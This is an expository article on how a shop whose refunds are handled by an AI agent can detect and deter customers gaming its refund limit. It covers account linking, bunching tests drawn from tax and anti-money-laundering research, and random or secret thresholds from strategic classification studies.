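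A shared counter for the whole shop, or for one product, catches a group without identifying its members. Fernandez warns that it may produce false alarms when many legitimate users are active at once. At the shop, a badly packed batch of glass jars could lead to fifty honest claims in a day. A malicious person could also switch off automatic refunds for everyone by filing enough bad claims. The counter makes more sense as an emergency brake, set well above normal volumes, than as the main control.

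### Adding up accounts that belong together

The shop can also apply one total limit to all the accounts that seem to have the same owner. This is straightforward when the owner is known. In Wang's system, the human owner must sign a certificate for each sub-agent. Every payment by a sub-agent also counts against the budget of the agent above it, so creating more sub-agents doesn't increase the total they can spend. A shop has no such certificates and has to infer ownership from details the accounts share.

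To apply a refund limit across accounts, a shop could start by listing the payment cards, devices and delivery addresses that each account has used, and connecting any two accounts with an entry in common. Suppose accounts A and B have paid with the same card, and B and C have logged in from the same phone. All three then form one group, although A and C share nothing directly. If each has received a $99 refund this month, each is under the shop's limit of $150 per customer, but the group's total of $297 exceeds it.

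Bank examiners look for similar connections. People sometimes use cash to buy low-value money orders in several places and deposit them later. FFIEC notes that these money orders may have sequential numbers, the same handwriting or the same small stamp. These details connect purchases that were each too small to report. Nearly identical wording can connect refund claims in the same way, as with the invented water damage.

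Linking makes each additional account more expensive. If the shop pays up to B dollars per apparent customer and a group has to spend a dollars to make one account look unconnected to the rest, N accounts bring in

N(B − a).

A new account costs almost nothing when it needs only an email address. If it must also have its own card, phone and delivery address, it might cost $60. With a cap of $150 per account, the group would still gain $90 on each one, so linking accounts that share these details would not be enough by itself. If the shop also lowered the cap to $50, the group would lose $10 on each new account.

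A group can get more cards and phones, but its members have to collect physical goods somewhere, so shared delivery addresses are harder to hide. A shop that sells lamps can therefore learn a lot by comparing addresses. This doesn't work for game credits or concert tickets, which have no delivery address.

Similar wording is probably becoming a less reliable sign that claims come from the same group. Members of a group can ask a language model to describe the same broken lamp in a hundred different ways, and honest customers who let the same AI assistant write their claims may send nearly identical messages. This is an inference from how people use these tools, but a shop that relied on wording alone would be taking a considerable risk.

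Payment details may also become less useful for linking accounts. Wang's agents use a new cryptocurrency address for each transaction so that observers can't connect their owner's payments. A shop that accepted these payments could not link accounts by comparing addresses. It could link them only if the owner later moved the money into a common wallet and the shop followed the public payment records. The feature would help a refund group avoid detection as well as it protects people who don't want strangers to track their spending.

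### Households, offices and false links

Most people who share an address are not committing fraud. Suppose a shop has 100,000 pairs of accounts with the same delivery address, and in 500 of them one person runs both accounts to get around the cap. Suppose also that the two accounts share a device in 80% of the dishonest pairs and 20% of the honest ones, and that they make near-identical claims within a month in 50% of the dishonest pairs and 0.1% of the honest ones. Each row of the table adds a condition.

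| What the two accounts share | Dishonest pairs | Honest pairs | Share that is dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | 500 | 99,500 | 0.5% |
| Address and device | 400 | 19,900 | 2% |
| Address, device and near-identical claims | 200 | 20 | 91% |

A shop that acted on the address alone would be wrong about 199 of every 200 pairs. Requiring all three signs makes a match fairly convincing, but it misses 300 of the 500 dishonest pairs. The calculation assumes that the signs occur independently within each group. If couples who share a tablet also tend to write their claims together, the 91% figure is too high.

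Honest customers in a large building can together exceed a per-address cap. Suppose each customer files a small claim once every ten months on average, and the shop allows three automatic refunds per address in any 30 days. If the claims are independent, the number from an address follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of unrelated events. The chance that an address exceeds the cap in a given month rises steeply with the number of customers who use it.

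| Customers at the address | Average claims a month | Chance of a fourth claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 in 260,000 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.9% |
| 50 | 5 | 73% |

A family would almost never reach the cap, but an office where 50 people receive parcels would exceed it in most months without any fraud. The problem gets worse if a program follows every connection. If one employee also ships to a large apartment building, and a neighbour there has used the same parcel locker as hundreds of other people, the program could merge thousands of strangers into a single "customer".

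The shop can reduce these errors by giving less weight to details that many accounts share. A card used by two accounts is a much stronger sign of common ownership than a parcel locker used by 600. The shop can also separate addresses by flat number and give long-standing customers their own allowance. But users can exploit each exception. For example, a group that learns that the shop ignores parcel lockers will have its orders sent to them.

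The harm from a false link depends on what the shop does with it. If linked accounts share one allowance for automatic refunds, about two claims a month from the office of 50 would go to an employee for review. The reviews would cost $22, and the claimants would wait a few days. If the shop closed linked accounts, it would lose 50 customers through the same error. An uncertain link can justify a review, but closing an account should require evidence that the claims themselves are false.

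Linking accounts also affects the privacy of all customers, including those who never ask for a refund, because the shop has to store and compare everyone's device identifiers, cards and past addresses. From these it can work out who lives together, who has moved out and who orders to someone else's home. The agent can also reveal this information to other customers, for example by telling someone that their claim needs a review because another person at the address has already had three refunds. It is safer for the agent to say only that an employee will review the claim.

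The shop can match addresses without showing them to staff by converting each one into a code with a secret key and comparing the codes. Codes made without a key would offer little protection, because anyone with a list of local addresses could convert them the same way and look for matches. Even with a key, the codes reveal which accounts share an address, so the shop has to restrict access to those groups too.

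Old links between accounts should also expire, so that someone who moves into a flat does not inherit the previous tenant's refund history and a couple who separate do not share an allowance for years afterwards. Some errors will remain, so customers need a way to explain that they have no connection with another account. An employee should then check the explanation and separate the accounts. The IRS seems to have skipped this step in most of the 54 cases where owners had a reasonable explanation.

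## Detecting an excess of requests just below the limit

A shop can look for gaming without linking any accounts by counting the refund claims it receives at each amount. If customers ignored the $100 limit, the number of claims would change gradually around $100. If they game it, claims will bunch just below $100, and there will usually be fewer than expected just above. Economists first tested for such bunching to study taxes. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) describes how the method spread to welfare programmes, education, regulation and private-sector prices.

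### The test step by step

Suppose the shop received the claims in the table below in one quarter. It sorts them into bins $5 wide and puts claims for exactly $100 in the bin below the limit, because the agent pays them. It then leaves out the four bins between $90 and $110, where gaming would distort the counts, and fits a straight line to the counts in the other eight. Researchers usually fit a more flexible curve, but a line is enough here. Extending the line between $90 and $110 predicts how many claims the shop would have received in that range without the limit.

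| Claim amount | Actual claims | Predicted claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70–75 | 104 | 102 | +2 |
| $75–80 | 95 | 98 | −3 |
| $80–85 | 94 | 94 | 0 |
| $85–90 | 91 | 90 | +1 |
| $90–95 (not in the fit) | 97 | 86 | +11 |
| $95–100 (not in the fit) | 151 | 82 | +69 |
| $100–105 (not in the fit) | 38 | 78 | −40 |
| $105–110 (not in the fit) | 54 | 74 | −20 |
| $110–115 | 71 | 70 | +1 |
| $115–120 | 63 | 66 | −3 |
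| $120–125 | 65 | 62 | +3 |
| $125–130 | 57 | 58 | −1 |

Let nⱼ be the actual number of claims in bin j and cⱼ the predicted number. The excess mass is the sum of the differences over the bins from $90 to $100:

B = Σ (nⱼ − cⱼ) = 11 + 69 = 80.

The missing mass is the shortfall over the bins from $100 to $110:

M = Σ (cⱼ − nⱼ) = 40 + 20 = 60.

The shop received 248 claims between $90 and $100, which is 80 (48%) more than the 168 the line predicts. Allowing for uncertainty in both the line and the counts, chance would typically move that difference by about 15 claims, so an excess of 80 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

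Customers could have trimmed up to 60 of the 80 extra claims from slightly more than $100. At least 20 must have come from somewhere else. They could be pieces of larger claims, made-up claims, or claims that customers cut down from much higher amounts.

In real data this gap can be large. *Discretion at the Margin* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) studied public purchasing in Colombia, where officials can use a faster procedure for purchases up to a published value. It found 49,631 more purchases just below the small-purchase limit than a smooth curve predicts, an excess equal to 86% of all purchases in the last 5% below the limit. In a separate comparison with agencies that had higher limits, the number of purchases missing between the limit and one and a half times its value was only 31% of the excess. Splitting did not explain much of the remainder. Purchases just under the limit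 were no more likely than other small purchases to have a similar purchase by the same agency within 45 days, though they were slightly more likely to have one that went to the same supplier.

The test assumes that people move in only one direction and not very far, and that the counts would follow a smooth curve without the limit. *Ready, Set, Bunch!*, a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, sets out both assumptions and describes the second as possibly fairly strong. Researchers usually repeat the calculation with different curves and gaps to see whether the answer changes.

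### A public limit on cryptocurrency exchanges

In 2019 the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, told its members to make cryptocurrency exchanges verify the identity of customers who trade at least 1,000 dollars or euros. Some countries required the check only at or above that amount, while others, including the United States, required it for every customer. Turkey had not introduced the check by mid-2020.

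Nershi (2025), in *How strong are international standards in practice*, used these differences to test whether customers sized their trades to avoid the check. Nershi collected trades of Bitcoin and Ethereum for ordinary currencies from the exchanges' data feeds between July 1 and September 3, 2020. The final sample covers 22 exchanges. Nershi sorted trades between 750 and 1,250 dollars or euros into bins 10 dollars or euros wide, left out those in the 100 dollars or euros just below the limit, and fitted a curve to the rest.

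On exchanges that checked identity only for trades at or above the limit, trades bunched just below it in five of the six combinations of cryptocurrency and currency. Exchanges that checked everyone or no one had no significant excess of trades below 1,000, so a general preference for amounts such as 950 is unlikely to explain the bunching.

For trades in dollars and euros, Nershi's measure of the excess was between 2 and 3. Nershi describes this as two to three times as many trades as expected, but the formula divides the excess by the average count in a single bin, and the range below the limit contains about ten bins. There were therefore roughly 20% to 30% more trades than expected. For Bitcoin trades in yen, the figure was about 80%. One Estonian exchange, Coinmetro, had almost seven times the expected number.

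The British Virgin Islands introduced the check on July 10, 2020, during the data collection. Among Bitcoin trades in a $500 range around the limit, the share in the $10 just below $1,000 then rose by 7.6 percentage points compared with unregulated exchanges. For Ethereum, the rise was 3.4 points. Nothing similar happened just below $500 or $1,500. But Nershi had only nine days of data from before the change, did not know when the exchanges began checking, and found that Bitcoin trades already bunched below $1,000 before the change.

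The check was free and required only some basic documents, and customers had to pass it only once. People who avoided it may have been hiding crime or may have disliked handing over identity papers. The trade records contain no names, and Nershi notes that the method cannot link any individual transaction to crime.

### A Danish bank's confidential limits

Banks also set confidential amounts above which a transaction triggers an alert for staff to review. *Searching for Smurfs* (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2023) tested whether customers of Spar Nord, a large Danish bank with about 440,000 clients where Jensen worked, had learned two of these amounts. "Smurfing" is another name for structuring. The data covered two types of transaction in 2019, with around 50,000 records of one and around 250,000 of the other.

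Jensen and colleagues added the excess below each limit to the shortfall above it and divided the sum by the total number of transactions. They repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the data and counted the result as evidence of splitting only if at least 95% of the estimates were above zero.

When 0.5% of the transactions in simulated data were split, every version of the test detected it. At 0.1%, the result depended on the size of the data set. In a set of 50,000 transactions, 106 smaller transactions replaced 49 large ones, and the test missed the splitting every time. In a set of 250,000, 554 smaller transactions replaced 249 large ones, and two of the three versions detected it.

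No version of the test found splitting in the bank's real data. This result is fairly convincing for the larger data set, where the estimates ran from −0.46% to 0.12%, whereas planting 0.5% in the simulations had produced estimates of at least 1.25%.

It is weaker for the smaller one. The estimates there were −0.97% and −3.22%, so the curve fitted these transactions badly. An error that large could hide splitting of 0.5% of transactions, which added only about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to the estimate in the simulations.

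The bank later removed the limit on the less common type of transaction. Jensen and colleagues compared the amounts from the last month under the limit with those from the same period a year later and found no significant difference. A two-month comparison gave the same result. Longer comparisons did show differences, but those periods overlapped with a Covid-19 lockdown, which the researchers consider the likely cause.

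This comparison was also much less sensitive than the simulations. At 2019 volumes, the bank would have had about 4,000 such transactions a month. The comparison used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test that, with samples of that size, detects a difference only if the share of transactions below some amount changes by about three percentage points or more.

### What the contrast says about secrecy

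Cryptocurrency customers bunched below a public limit, while bank customers did not visibly bunch below confidential ones. We would expect this difference if secrecy reduced bunching, but the two groups also differed in other ways.

Bank customers had less to gain from staying under the limit, because Spar Nord had additional rules that could flag transactions below its limits and did not flag everything above them. The bank may also have had few money launderers among its clients. Launderers who suspected a limit but did not know the amount might have split payments into very small pieces, which the test would miss because it looks for transactions close to the limit.

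A shop's limit would also be harder to keep secret than a bank's, because customers can infer it from how quickly they get refunds, whereas a bank can review an alert without the customer noticing. Even if secrecy fully explained the Danish result, the result would apply only to a shop that hid from customers whether the agent or an employee had made a decision.

### Spanish firms that stayed below closer monitoring

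Tax data give a better idea of how far people will go to avoid scrutiny. Spain's tax authority has a special unit for firms with annual revenue above €6 million. These firms pay the same tax rates as slightly smaller ones, but the unit has more auditors per firm, and they are more experienced. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), in *Under the Radar*, examined about 285,000 accounts from 1995 to 2007 with reported revenue between €3 million and €9 million.

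Firms bunched just below €6 million in every year. Firms within reach of the limit, including those that did not react to it, reported about €94,000 (1.6%) less revenue on average. Those that reacted reported between €276,000 and €520,000 less. By contrast, firms did not bunch below a different revenue limit that gave smaller firms a corporate tax rate five percentage points lower. The version published in 2018 reaches the same main conclusion, that firms bunch to avoid stricter enforcement.

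Bunching was strongest among firms that sold mainly to other businesses. Auditors can compare these firms' records with their customers' records. Bunching was roughly half as strong among retailers, restaurants and hotels. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez point out that restaurants may well evade more tax overall, but extra auditors threaten them less because cash sales leave little evidence.

A shop could see the same pattern. Customers with false claims have more reason to avoid an employee who can check the carrier's records than one who has to take their word that a jar arrived broken. Little bunching in the claims for a product therefore doesn't mean that few of them are false.

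Other figures in the accounts suggest that some firms were misreporting. If firms had really produced less to stay under €6 million, spending on materials and on wages should both have jumped as a share of revenue just above the limit. The wage share did jump, but the materials share fell sharply. A shop could similarly compare the account age, type of product or quality of evidence in claims just below its limit with those in other claims.

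### Prices and round numbers

Refund claims often follow prices, which cluster at certain amounts. If the shop sells many lamps for $99, it will receive many claims for $99 even if nobody knows about the limit. In *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026), a study based on interviews with merchants and platform workers, one worker describes a cut-off of 20 yuan (about $3) for appeals by buyers who want a refund without returning the goods. Shops commonly price cheap goods at 19.9 yuan, so an excess of claims just below 20 would be weak evidence that buyers are gaming the cut-off.

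The shop can correct for this by dividing claims by orders. In the example, it received 151 claims between $95 and $100, while the line predicts 82. Suppose it sold 5,500 items in that price range, while the smooth trend in its sales predicts 3,000. The actual and predicted claim rates are then both 2.7%, and the apparent excess comes entirely from the extra sales. An excess that remains after this correction is better evidence of gaming.

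A change in the limit also helps show whether the limit caused the excess, because round numbers and prices don't move with it. Colombia ties its purchasing limits to the minimum wage, so they change every January. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño tested for bunching at the previous year's limit and found none. They also found none at the upper limit for consulting contracts, which follow the same procedure at any value. In Chile, an excess below one purchasing limit disappeared after the government abolished that limit.

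### Small samples, several limits and cautious users

A shop with a tenth of the claims in the example would find 25 claims between $90 and $100, where the line predicts 17. An excess that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. If the shop ran the test every month, it would have more than a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Combining several months of claims would help, provided the limit stayed the same.

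The usual confidence intervals can also fail when few people bunch. Huang (2026), in *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs*, studied this for tax thresholds where only the rate on additional income changes. If nobody in the sample bunches, a common method gives an interval of zero width, which looks like certainty that people do not respond. Huang also describes how nobody can observe how many people would have chosen the amounts inside the gap without the threshold. Different combinations of natural choices and deliberate responses can therefore produce identical records, and more data would not help distinguish them.

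Several limits close together cause a related problem. If the shop requires photographs above $80 and an employee's review above $100, claims that pile up below $80 will distort the line used to judge the bins below $100. *Causal Inference under Threshold Manipulation* (2025) presents a method for several thresholds at once, but it assumes that the bunching at each threshold stays within a set distance of it. Testing many limits also produces more false alarms. Burning Cost, a blog about insurance pricing software, recommends that insurers apply a statistical correction for this when they test all their mileage bands together.

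Pooling data from before and after a change in the limit has a similar effect. If the limit was $80 for half the year and $100 for the other half, the records will contain two smaller pile-ups. The Colombian study avoided this by dividing each purchase by the limit that applied at the time. By the same method, a $76 claim under an $80 limit and a $95 claim under a $100 limit both count as 95% of the limit.

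Users who aim well below the limit are the hardest to detect, as with the travel claims of about $400 under a $500 limit. Suppose the 80 extra claims in the example were all between $80 and $85, and the counts from $90 to $100 matched the original prediction. The shop uses the $80–85 bin to fit its line, so the extra claims would raise the number it predicts just below the limit. It would then find 24 fewer claims there than predicted, even though 80 customers were gaming the limit.

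*Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2024) found this bias in simulations of taxpayers who could not choose their income precisely. The standard method underestimated their response to taxes by up to half, and in some settings its 95% confidence intervals missed the true value more than 90% of the time. The paper's alternative method uses the shape of the whole pile-up instead of a fixed gap. A shop could start by plotting the counts over a wide range and looking for unexpected humps.

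### Why an excess does not identify a false claim

Even a clear excess can't be used to tell whether a particular customer lied. The shop in the example received 248 claims between $90 and $100, and about 168 of them would probably have arrived anyway. If half of the 80 extra claims came from honest customers who gave up a few dollars to avoid a delay, the other 40 were false claims made in that range because of the limit. Refusing all 248 would punish far more honest customers than dishonest ones, much as the IRS did when it seized money based only on the pattern of deposits.

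The shop can use the result to decide where to investigate. It could check the evidence behind a sample of claims between $90 and $100, or compare how often customers in that range withdraw a claim and file a smaller one.

### What to log before changing the limit

The test is only as good as the records behind it. For each request, the shop should keep:

- the amount the customer first asked for, any later amounts, and the amount paid
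- the limit in force for that customer at that moment
- the price of the order and any other refunds or credits on it
- whether the agent or an employee decided, and how long the customer waited
- withdrawn claims, links to other accounts, and the result of any later check

The customer's original amount matters because the agent itself can cause bunching. If a customer asks for $120 and the agent offers $100 to settle the matter immediately, the payment record alone makes it look as if the customer kept the request to the limit. The shop should also keep the conversation, at least for a while, so that it can tell who proposed the lower figure.

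Later refunds on the same order can show that a user stayed under the limit only at first. In Colombia, where officials can increase a contract's value after awarding it, 46% of the contracts that bunched below the higher of the two purchasing limits ended up above it. At the shop, a $99 refund and then a $40 credit for the same order a week later would fit this pattern.

Before changing the limit, the shop should write down which bins it will compare and for how long, so it can't choose the most favorable comparison afterwards. It should also leave the limit unchanged for some customers. Otherwise a holiday season or a faulty batch of lamps could look like an effect of the change, as the lockdown did in the Danish data.

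Suppose the shop raises the limit to $150 for half of its customers, chosen at random. In the year before, each half filed 496 claims between $90 and $100. In the year after, the half with the new limit files 350 and the other half files 480. Claims fell by 146 with the new limit and by 16 without it, so raising the limit accounts for a drop of about 130. The test had estimated an excess of 160 per half over a year, so most of that excess appears to have been a response to the limit.

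The shop must then find out where those claims went. Some customers will now ask for the full amount they lost, while others may claim $145 for a $95 loss. Some claims may also have moved to a different channel. When Chile raised the ceiling for a simplified form of direct purchase, ordinary tenders in the affected range fell by 82% because officials had switched to the simpler procedure. Similarly, a shop that raised its refund limit but counted only cash refunds could see fewer claims near the old limit and miss a rise in store credit.

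## Keeping the limit secret or drawing it at random

A shop can detect that customers are aiming at its limit by counting claims near $100. It could make the limit harder to target by keeping the figure secret or drawing it at random from a range. It could even announce the range. Researchers in strategic classification have studied both ideas.

### A rule, a response and a score

*Strategic Classification* (2015) set out the standard model as a game with two moves. An operator, such as a bank or a shop, first commits to a rule and publishes it. Each user then decides whether to change what the operator sees. If x is the user's true situation, f(u) is the benefit of presenting u instead, and c(x, u) is the cost of the change, the user presents whichever u gives the largest value of

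f(u) − c(x, u).

The operator then applies the rule, and the rule's score is the share of its decisions that are right for the true x. A rule that was perfect on old records can score badly once people respond to it.

In this model, an operator can often defend a fixed rule by making it stricter. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which applicants have scores from 1 to 100 and those with 50 or more are qualified. Gaining each extra point uses up a third of what acceptance is worth to an applicant. With a pass mark of 50, applicants with 48 or 49 raise their scores and get in. With a pass mark of 52, nobody below 50 finds it worthwhile to do so, and the operator gets every decision right. However, applicants with 50 or 51 now have to raise their scores to be accepted, even though they were already qualified.

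If a shop lowers its refund limit from $100 to $90, someone with a false claim asks for $90. Each false claim then pays $10 less, but the lower limit doesn't deter anyone by making false claims harder, because changing a made-up amount takes no effort.

### Drawing the limit from $50 to $150

Suppose the shop draws a separate limit for each claim, with every amount from $50 to $150 equally likely, and customers know this. The agent pays any claim that is no larger than its limit. Reviewers catch every false claim they see, but the customer suffers no penalty. A claim for x dollars within the range then has a (150 − x)/100 chance of payment without review, so a false claim brings in an average of

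x(150 − x)/100.

This is highest at x = 75, where it equals $56.25.

| Amount claimed | Chance the agent pays without review | Average gain from a false claim | Gain under a fixed $100 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 100% | $50 | $50 |
| $75 | 75% | $56.25 | $75 |
| $90 | 60% | $54 | $90 |
| $100 | 50% | $50 | $100 |
| $120 | 30% | $36 | $0 |
| $140 | 10% | $14 | $0 |

The most a false claim can bring in falls from a guaranteed $100 to an average of $56.25. Some honest customers are worse off, because an employee now reviews 40% of genuine $90 claims, which the agent always paid under the fixed limit. The change helps customers with genuine $120 claims, since the agent now pays 30% of these immediately.

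The savings depend on the size of the genuine claims. In a month with 100 genuine claims for $90 each and ten false ones, the shop loses $1,000 to the false claims under the fixed limit and reviews nothing. Under the random limit, it loses $562.50 to false claims for $75 each and spends $425 on reviews, for a total of $987.50. This saves $12.50, but 40 honest customers have to wait for a review. If the genuine claims were for $40 each instead, none of them would need a review, and the total would be $587.50.

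The random limit compares well with a lower fixed one. A fixed limit of $56.25 would hold false claims to the same amount, but it would send all 100 genuine $90 claims to an employee and cost $1,562.50.

A narrow range achieves much less. If the shop draws from $90 to $110, a false claim for $90 is always paid, and claiming more lowers the average payout. For someone making a false claim, the effect is the same as lowering the limit to $90. The same happens whenever the bottom of the range is at least half the top.

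Braverman and Garg's main theorem suggests another way to choose the odds. They measure a rule's efficiency as its accuracy minus what qualified people spend on changing their features. For a broad class of costs, they proved that some random rule achieves the highest possible efficiency while giving nobody a reason to change their features. In their smallest example, half the applicants are qualified, and an unqualified one can pass as qualified for half of what acceptance is worth. Any fixed rule is right only half the time. If the operator instead accepts everyone who looks qualified and a random half of those who don't, unqualified applicants gain nothing by pretending, and the operator is right 75% of the time.

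A shop can apply the same principle to claims above $50 by having the agent pay a claim of x dollars without review with probability 50/x. A false claim above $50 then brings in $50 on average, whatever its size, so the claimant has no reason to lower it. An employee would review 44% of genuine $90 claims, close to the 40% in the example above. But the agent would pay one in ten false $500 claims, so a shop would probably also want a ceiling.

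### Fresh draws and retries

These averages assume that each customer gets one attempt. A customer who can withdraw a claim as soon as the agent mentions a review can try again, and if every attempt gets a fresh draw, persistence pays. A claim for $140 passes only 10% of the time, but the chance that it passes at least once in 20 attempts is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%.

The table gives the best amount to ask for when someone keeps filing the same false claim until the agent pays it or the attempts run out.

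| Attempts | Best amount to claim | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $75 | $56 |
| 2 | $93 | $76 |
| 3 | $103 | $88 |
| 5 | $113 | $102 |
| 20 | $134 | $130 |

With five attempts, a false claim already brings in slightly more than under the fixed $100 limit. A shop that adopted a random limit without controlling retries would therefore make its agent easier to exploit.

The shop could instead draw one limit for each customer and keep it. Retrying the same amount would then achieve nothing, but the customer could search for the limit, and five answers would narrow it to a range of about $3. Half of all customers would have limits above $100. A group with ten accounts could find the limit on each and use the highest, which would average about $141. One advantage over a single limit for everyone is that a customer who posts their limit on a forum reveals nothing about other customers' limits.

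A better compromise is to draw one random limit for each underlying claim. The shop draws the limit when a customer first reports a problem with a particular item, and applies it to all the customer's later requests for that item. Someone who files the same $140 claim 20 times then gets the same answer each time.

Keeping the draw isn't enough, because a customer could ask for $150, then $145, and so on down until the agent paid. They would collect almost their whole limit, which averages $100, so the shop would gain almost nothing. Once a claim for an item has gone to an employee, any later claim for that item must therefore go to an employee too, however small.

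For this to work, the shop has to recognise when two requests concern the same item. It should check the order record, because a customer can describe the same lamp as cracked one day and missing the next. The draw and the escalation must still stand if the customer withdraws the claim, and they must apply equally in chat, by email and on the phone. Before a customer files a claim, the agent also shouldn't say whether a given amount would be approved instantly.

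A program can draw the limits without storing them by computing each one from the order number and a secret key. The same item then always gets the same limit, and nobody without the key can predict it. A language model is a poor choice for this job because a customer might talk it into drawing again.

Honest customers lose some flexibility under this arrangement. For example, someone who types $190 instead of $19 has to wait for an employee even after correcting the mistake. A customer with many orders also gets many draws, so the shop still needs a cumulative limit. Twenty false claims for $75 on twenty different orders would bring in $1,125 on average.

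### How mixing rules discourages gaming

Geary and Gouk's *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) gives the fullest account of why random rules work. In their model, the operator publishes a set of rules and the probability of each, then draws one at random for every decision. A fixed rule is the case where one rule has a probability of 100%, so the best random rule is always at least as accurate as the best fixed one. Geary and Gouk attribute any improvement to three mechanisms, which they call deterrence, settling and dilution.

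Choosing checks at random can deter false claims by making them unprofitable. The shop might decide each $100 claim with one of two checks, chosen by a coin toss. One examines the photograph of the damage and the other examines the account's history, and beating either would cost a user with a false claim $60. If the shop used only the photograph check, the user would gain $40. With the coin toss, spending $60 to beat one check gives only a half chance of $100, worth $50 on average, and beating both would cost $120. The user gives up because either option would lose money on average.

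Some users who already pass one of the checks settle for that. A user with a good account history has a 50% chance of being paid without doing anything. Faking a photograph would raise their average payment by $50 but cost $60, so they don't fake one.

Dilution occurs when a user could beat either rule alone but could not beat both at once, or could do so only with more effort than it is worth. In one of Geary and Gouk's examples, honest users stand at both ends of a line and dishonest ones in the middle. One rule accepts people at the left end, the other accepts people at the right, and a coin toss decides which rule applies. A dishonest user can move to either end but succeeds only half the time, because only one rule accepts people there. The best fixed rule is wrong in 61% of cases and the coin toss in 50%.

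The same mechanisms also discourage honest users who would have to change something to pass. A random rule therefore improves accuracy only if the people it discourages are mostly dishonest. Geary and Gouk proved that mixing two rules can harm an honest user only if at least one of the rules would reject that user's true details. They conclude that the rules in a mixture should each be accurate but have different weaknesses.

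The coin toss also deters no one when gaming is very cheap or very expensive. If each check costs $40 to beat, the user beats both for $80 and still makes $20. If each costs $110, nobody would beat even one, with or without the toss. In this example, the coin toss deters people only when each check costs between $50 and $100 to beat.

Geary and Gouk found the same pattern in experiments with simulated users and three public datasets, on credit card fraud, credit scoring and house prices. The fixed rule was whichever decision tree in a pool of good trees stayed most accurate under gaming. The random rule was an equal mixture of two trees from the same pool, the best of 2,000 sampled pairs. They then varied how hard it was for users to game the rules.

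At the gaming cost where the gap between the two kinds of rule was widest, the mixture improved accuracy by 0.13 on the fraud data, 0.08 on the credit data and 0.15 on the house data, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. When the cost was too high for gaming, both kinds of rule kept their ordinary accuracy, and when it was low enough for anyone to game the rules, both fell to 0.5. At one intermediate cost, the mixture did worse than the fixed tree on the credit data. The three gains are therefore best cases, and the researchers measured them on a single division of the data.

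Two rules captured most of the benefit. When Geary and Gouk tried larger mixtures from a pool of 30 trees, accuracy rose a little further on the fraud data, but extra trees sometimes reduced it on the other two datasets. A refund limit behaves similarly. If the shop picks a limit of $67 or $133 by coin toss, a false claim brings in at best about $67 on average. Using just these two limits achieves roughly three quarters of the reduction that comes from drawing the limit from the full range of $50 to $150.

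Randomizing works less well for limits than for checks, because a low enough request falls within every possible limit. A shop could still randomize both, by drawing a limit at random and also choosing at random whether to ask for a photograph or the return of the item. Someone with a false claim would then have to prepare for either request.

### How a secret rule can help

Keeping the limit secret can work better than publishing it or drawing it at random if users' mistaken beliefs about it suit the operator. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and only people with at least 1.9 are qualified. Raising a score by one point takes as much effort as acceptance is worth. The best pass mark the operator can publish is 2, but everyone with a score of at least 1 then raises it to 2, so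 the operator judges 55% of people correctly.

Suppose the pass mark is 2, but everyone believes there is a 90% chance it is 1.8 and a 10% chance it is 2. The operator confirms only that it is one of the two. Unqualified people would have to move another 0.2, from 1.8 to 2, for an extra 10% chance of acceptance. That isn't worthwhile for them, so they stop at 1.8 or stay where they are, and fail. Qualified people are close enough to 2 for the last step to be worthwhile. The operator gets every decision right without lying.

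The equivalent at the shop would be a widespread belief that the limit is probably $110 when it is $100. People with false claims would ask for $110, and their claims would go to an employee. But one customer would correct the belief by mentioning that a claim for $100 was instant and one for $105 wasn't.

*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) assumes much more cautious users. The operator publishes a set of possible rules and privately uses one of them. Users change their features only if the change would satisfy every rule in the set. In a test on artificial data, a rule that accounted for gaming but had no ambiguity was right 88.4% of the time. Accuracy was 94.5% when the operator published two possible rules and 99.2% when it published three.

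Those gains came from uncertainty about what the rule measured. Hikri and Rosenfeld proved that hiding only the threshold, within a known range, has the same effect as making changes somewhat harder. Hiding the threshold can reduce gaming, but it can't raise the best possible accuracy above what the operator could achieve if nobody gamed. On employment data, they found that accuracy rose as they permitted more ambiguity and then levelled off.

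A cautious customer who knew only that the shop's limit was between $50 and $150 would ask for $50. An honest customer who wants to avoid a delay might do this, but someone who loses nothing when a false claim goes to review can gamble on $75 or more.

### What happens when users compare notes

*Strategic Classification* warns that "Secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem", since rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from decisions. For example, *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions a German campaign that asked the public to donate their data so it could reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company.

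Geary and Gouk tested how long secrecy lasts. They hid one decision tree among six candidates and had simulated users respond to it one after another. Each user reported the outcome to the rest, with 5% of reports wrong, and everyone updated their beliefs.

At first, the secret tree was at least as accurate as the published mixture on the fraud data, and its early advantage was substantially larger on the other two datasets. But on the fraud data, within 100 pooled reports, the secret tree became only as accurate as it would have been if the operator had published it, and less accurate than the mixture. Pooling reports could not weaken the mixture in this way, because users already knew its odds and could not learn from past decisions which tree would decide their own case.

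Cautious users of the kind Hikri and Rosenfeld describe take longer to find out because they avoid every situation in which the possible rules disagree, and so learn little from their outcomes. On the credit and house data, they never identified the hidden tree by watching alone. When Geary and Gouk had users probe deliberately 5% of the time, accuracy fell to the published level on all three datasets.

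Real customers don't start with a list of six candidates, and they don't report every outcome to each other, so they might need more than 100 decisions. But a refund limit is a single number, which is much simpler than a decision tree. It is also harder to hide than the Danish bank's confidential limits, unless the shop conceals whether the agent or an employee decided.

### Who loses when the rule is secret

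Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the increase in an operator's error rate when users have to guess its rule instead of reading it. They measured it on 20,222 loan applications from the lending site Prosper. The lender used a rule that accounted for gaming, and each simulated applicant tried to infer it from a sample of other people's results.

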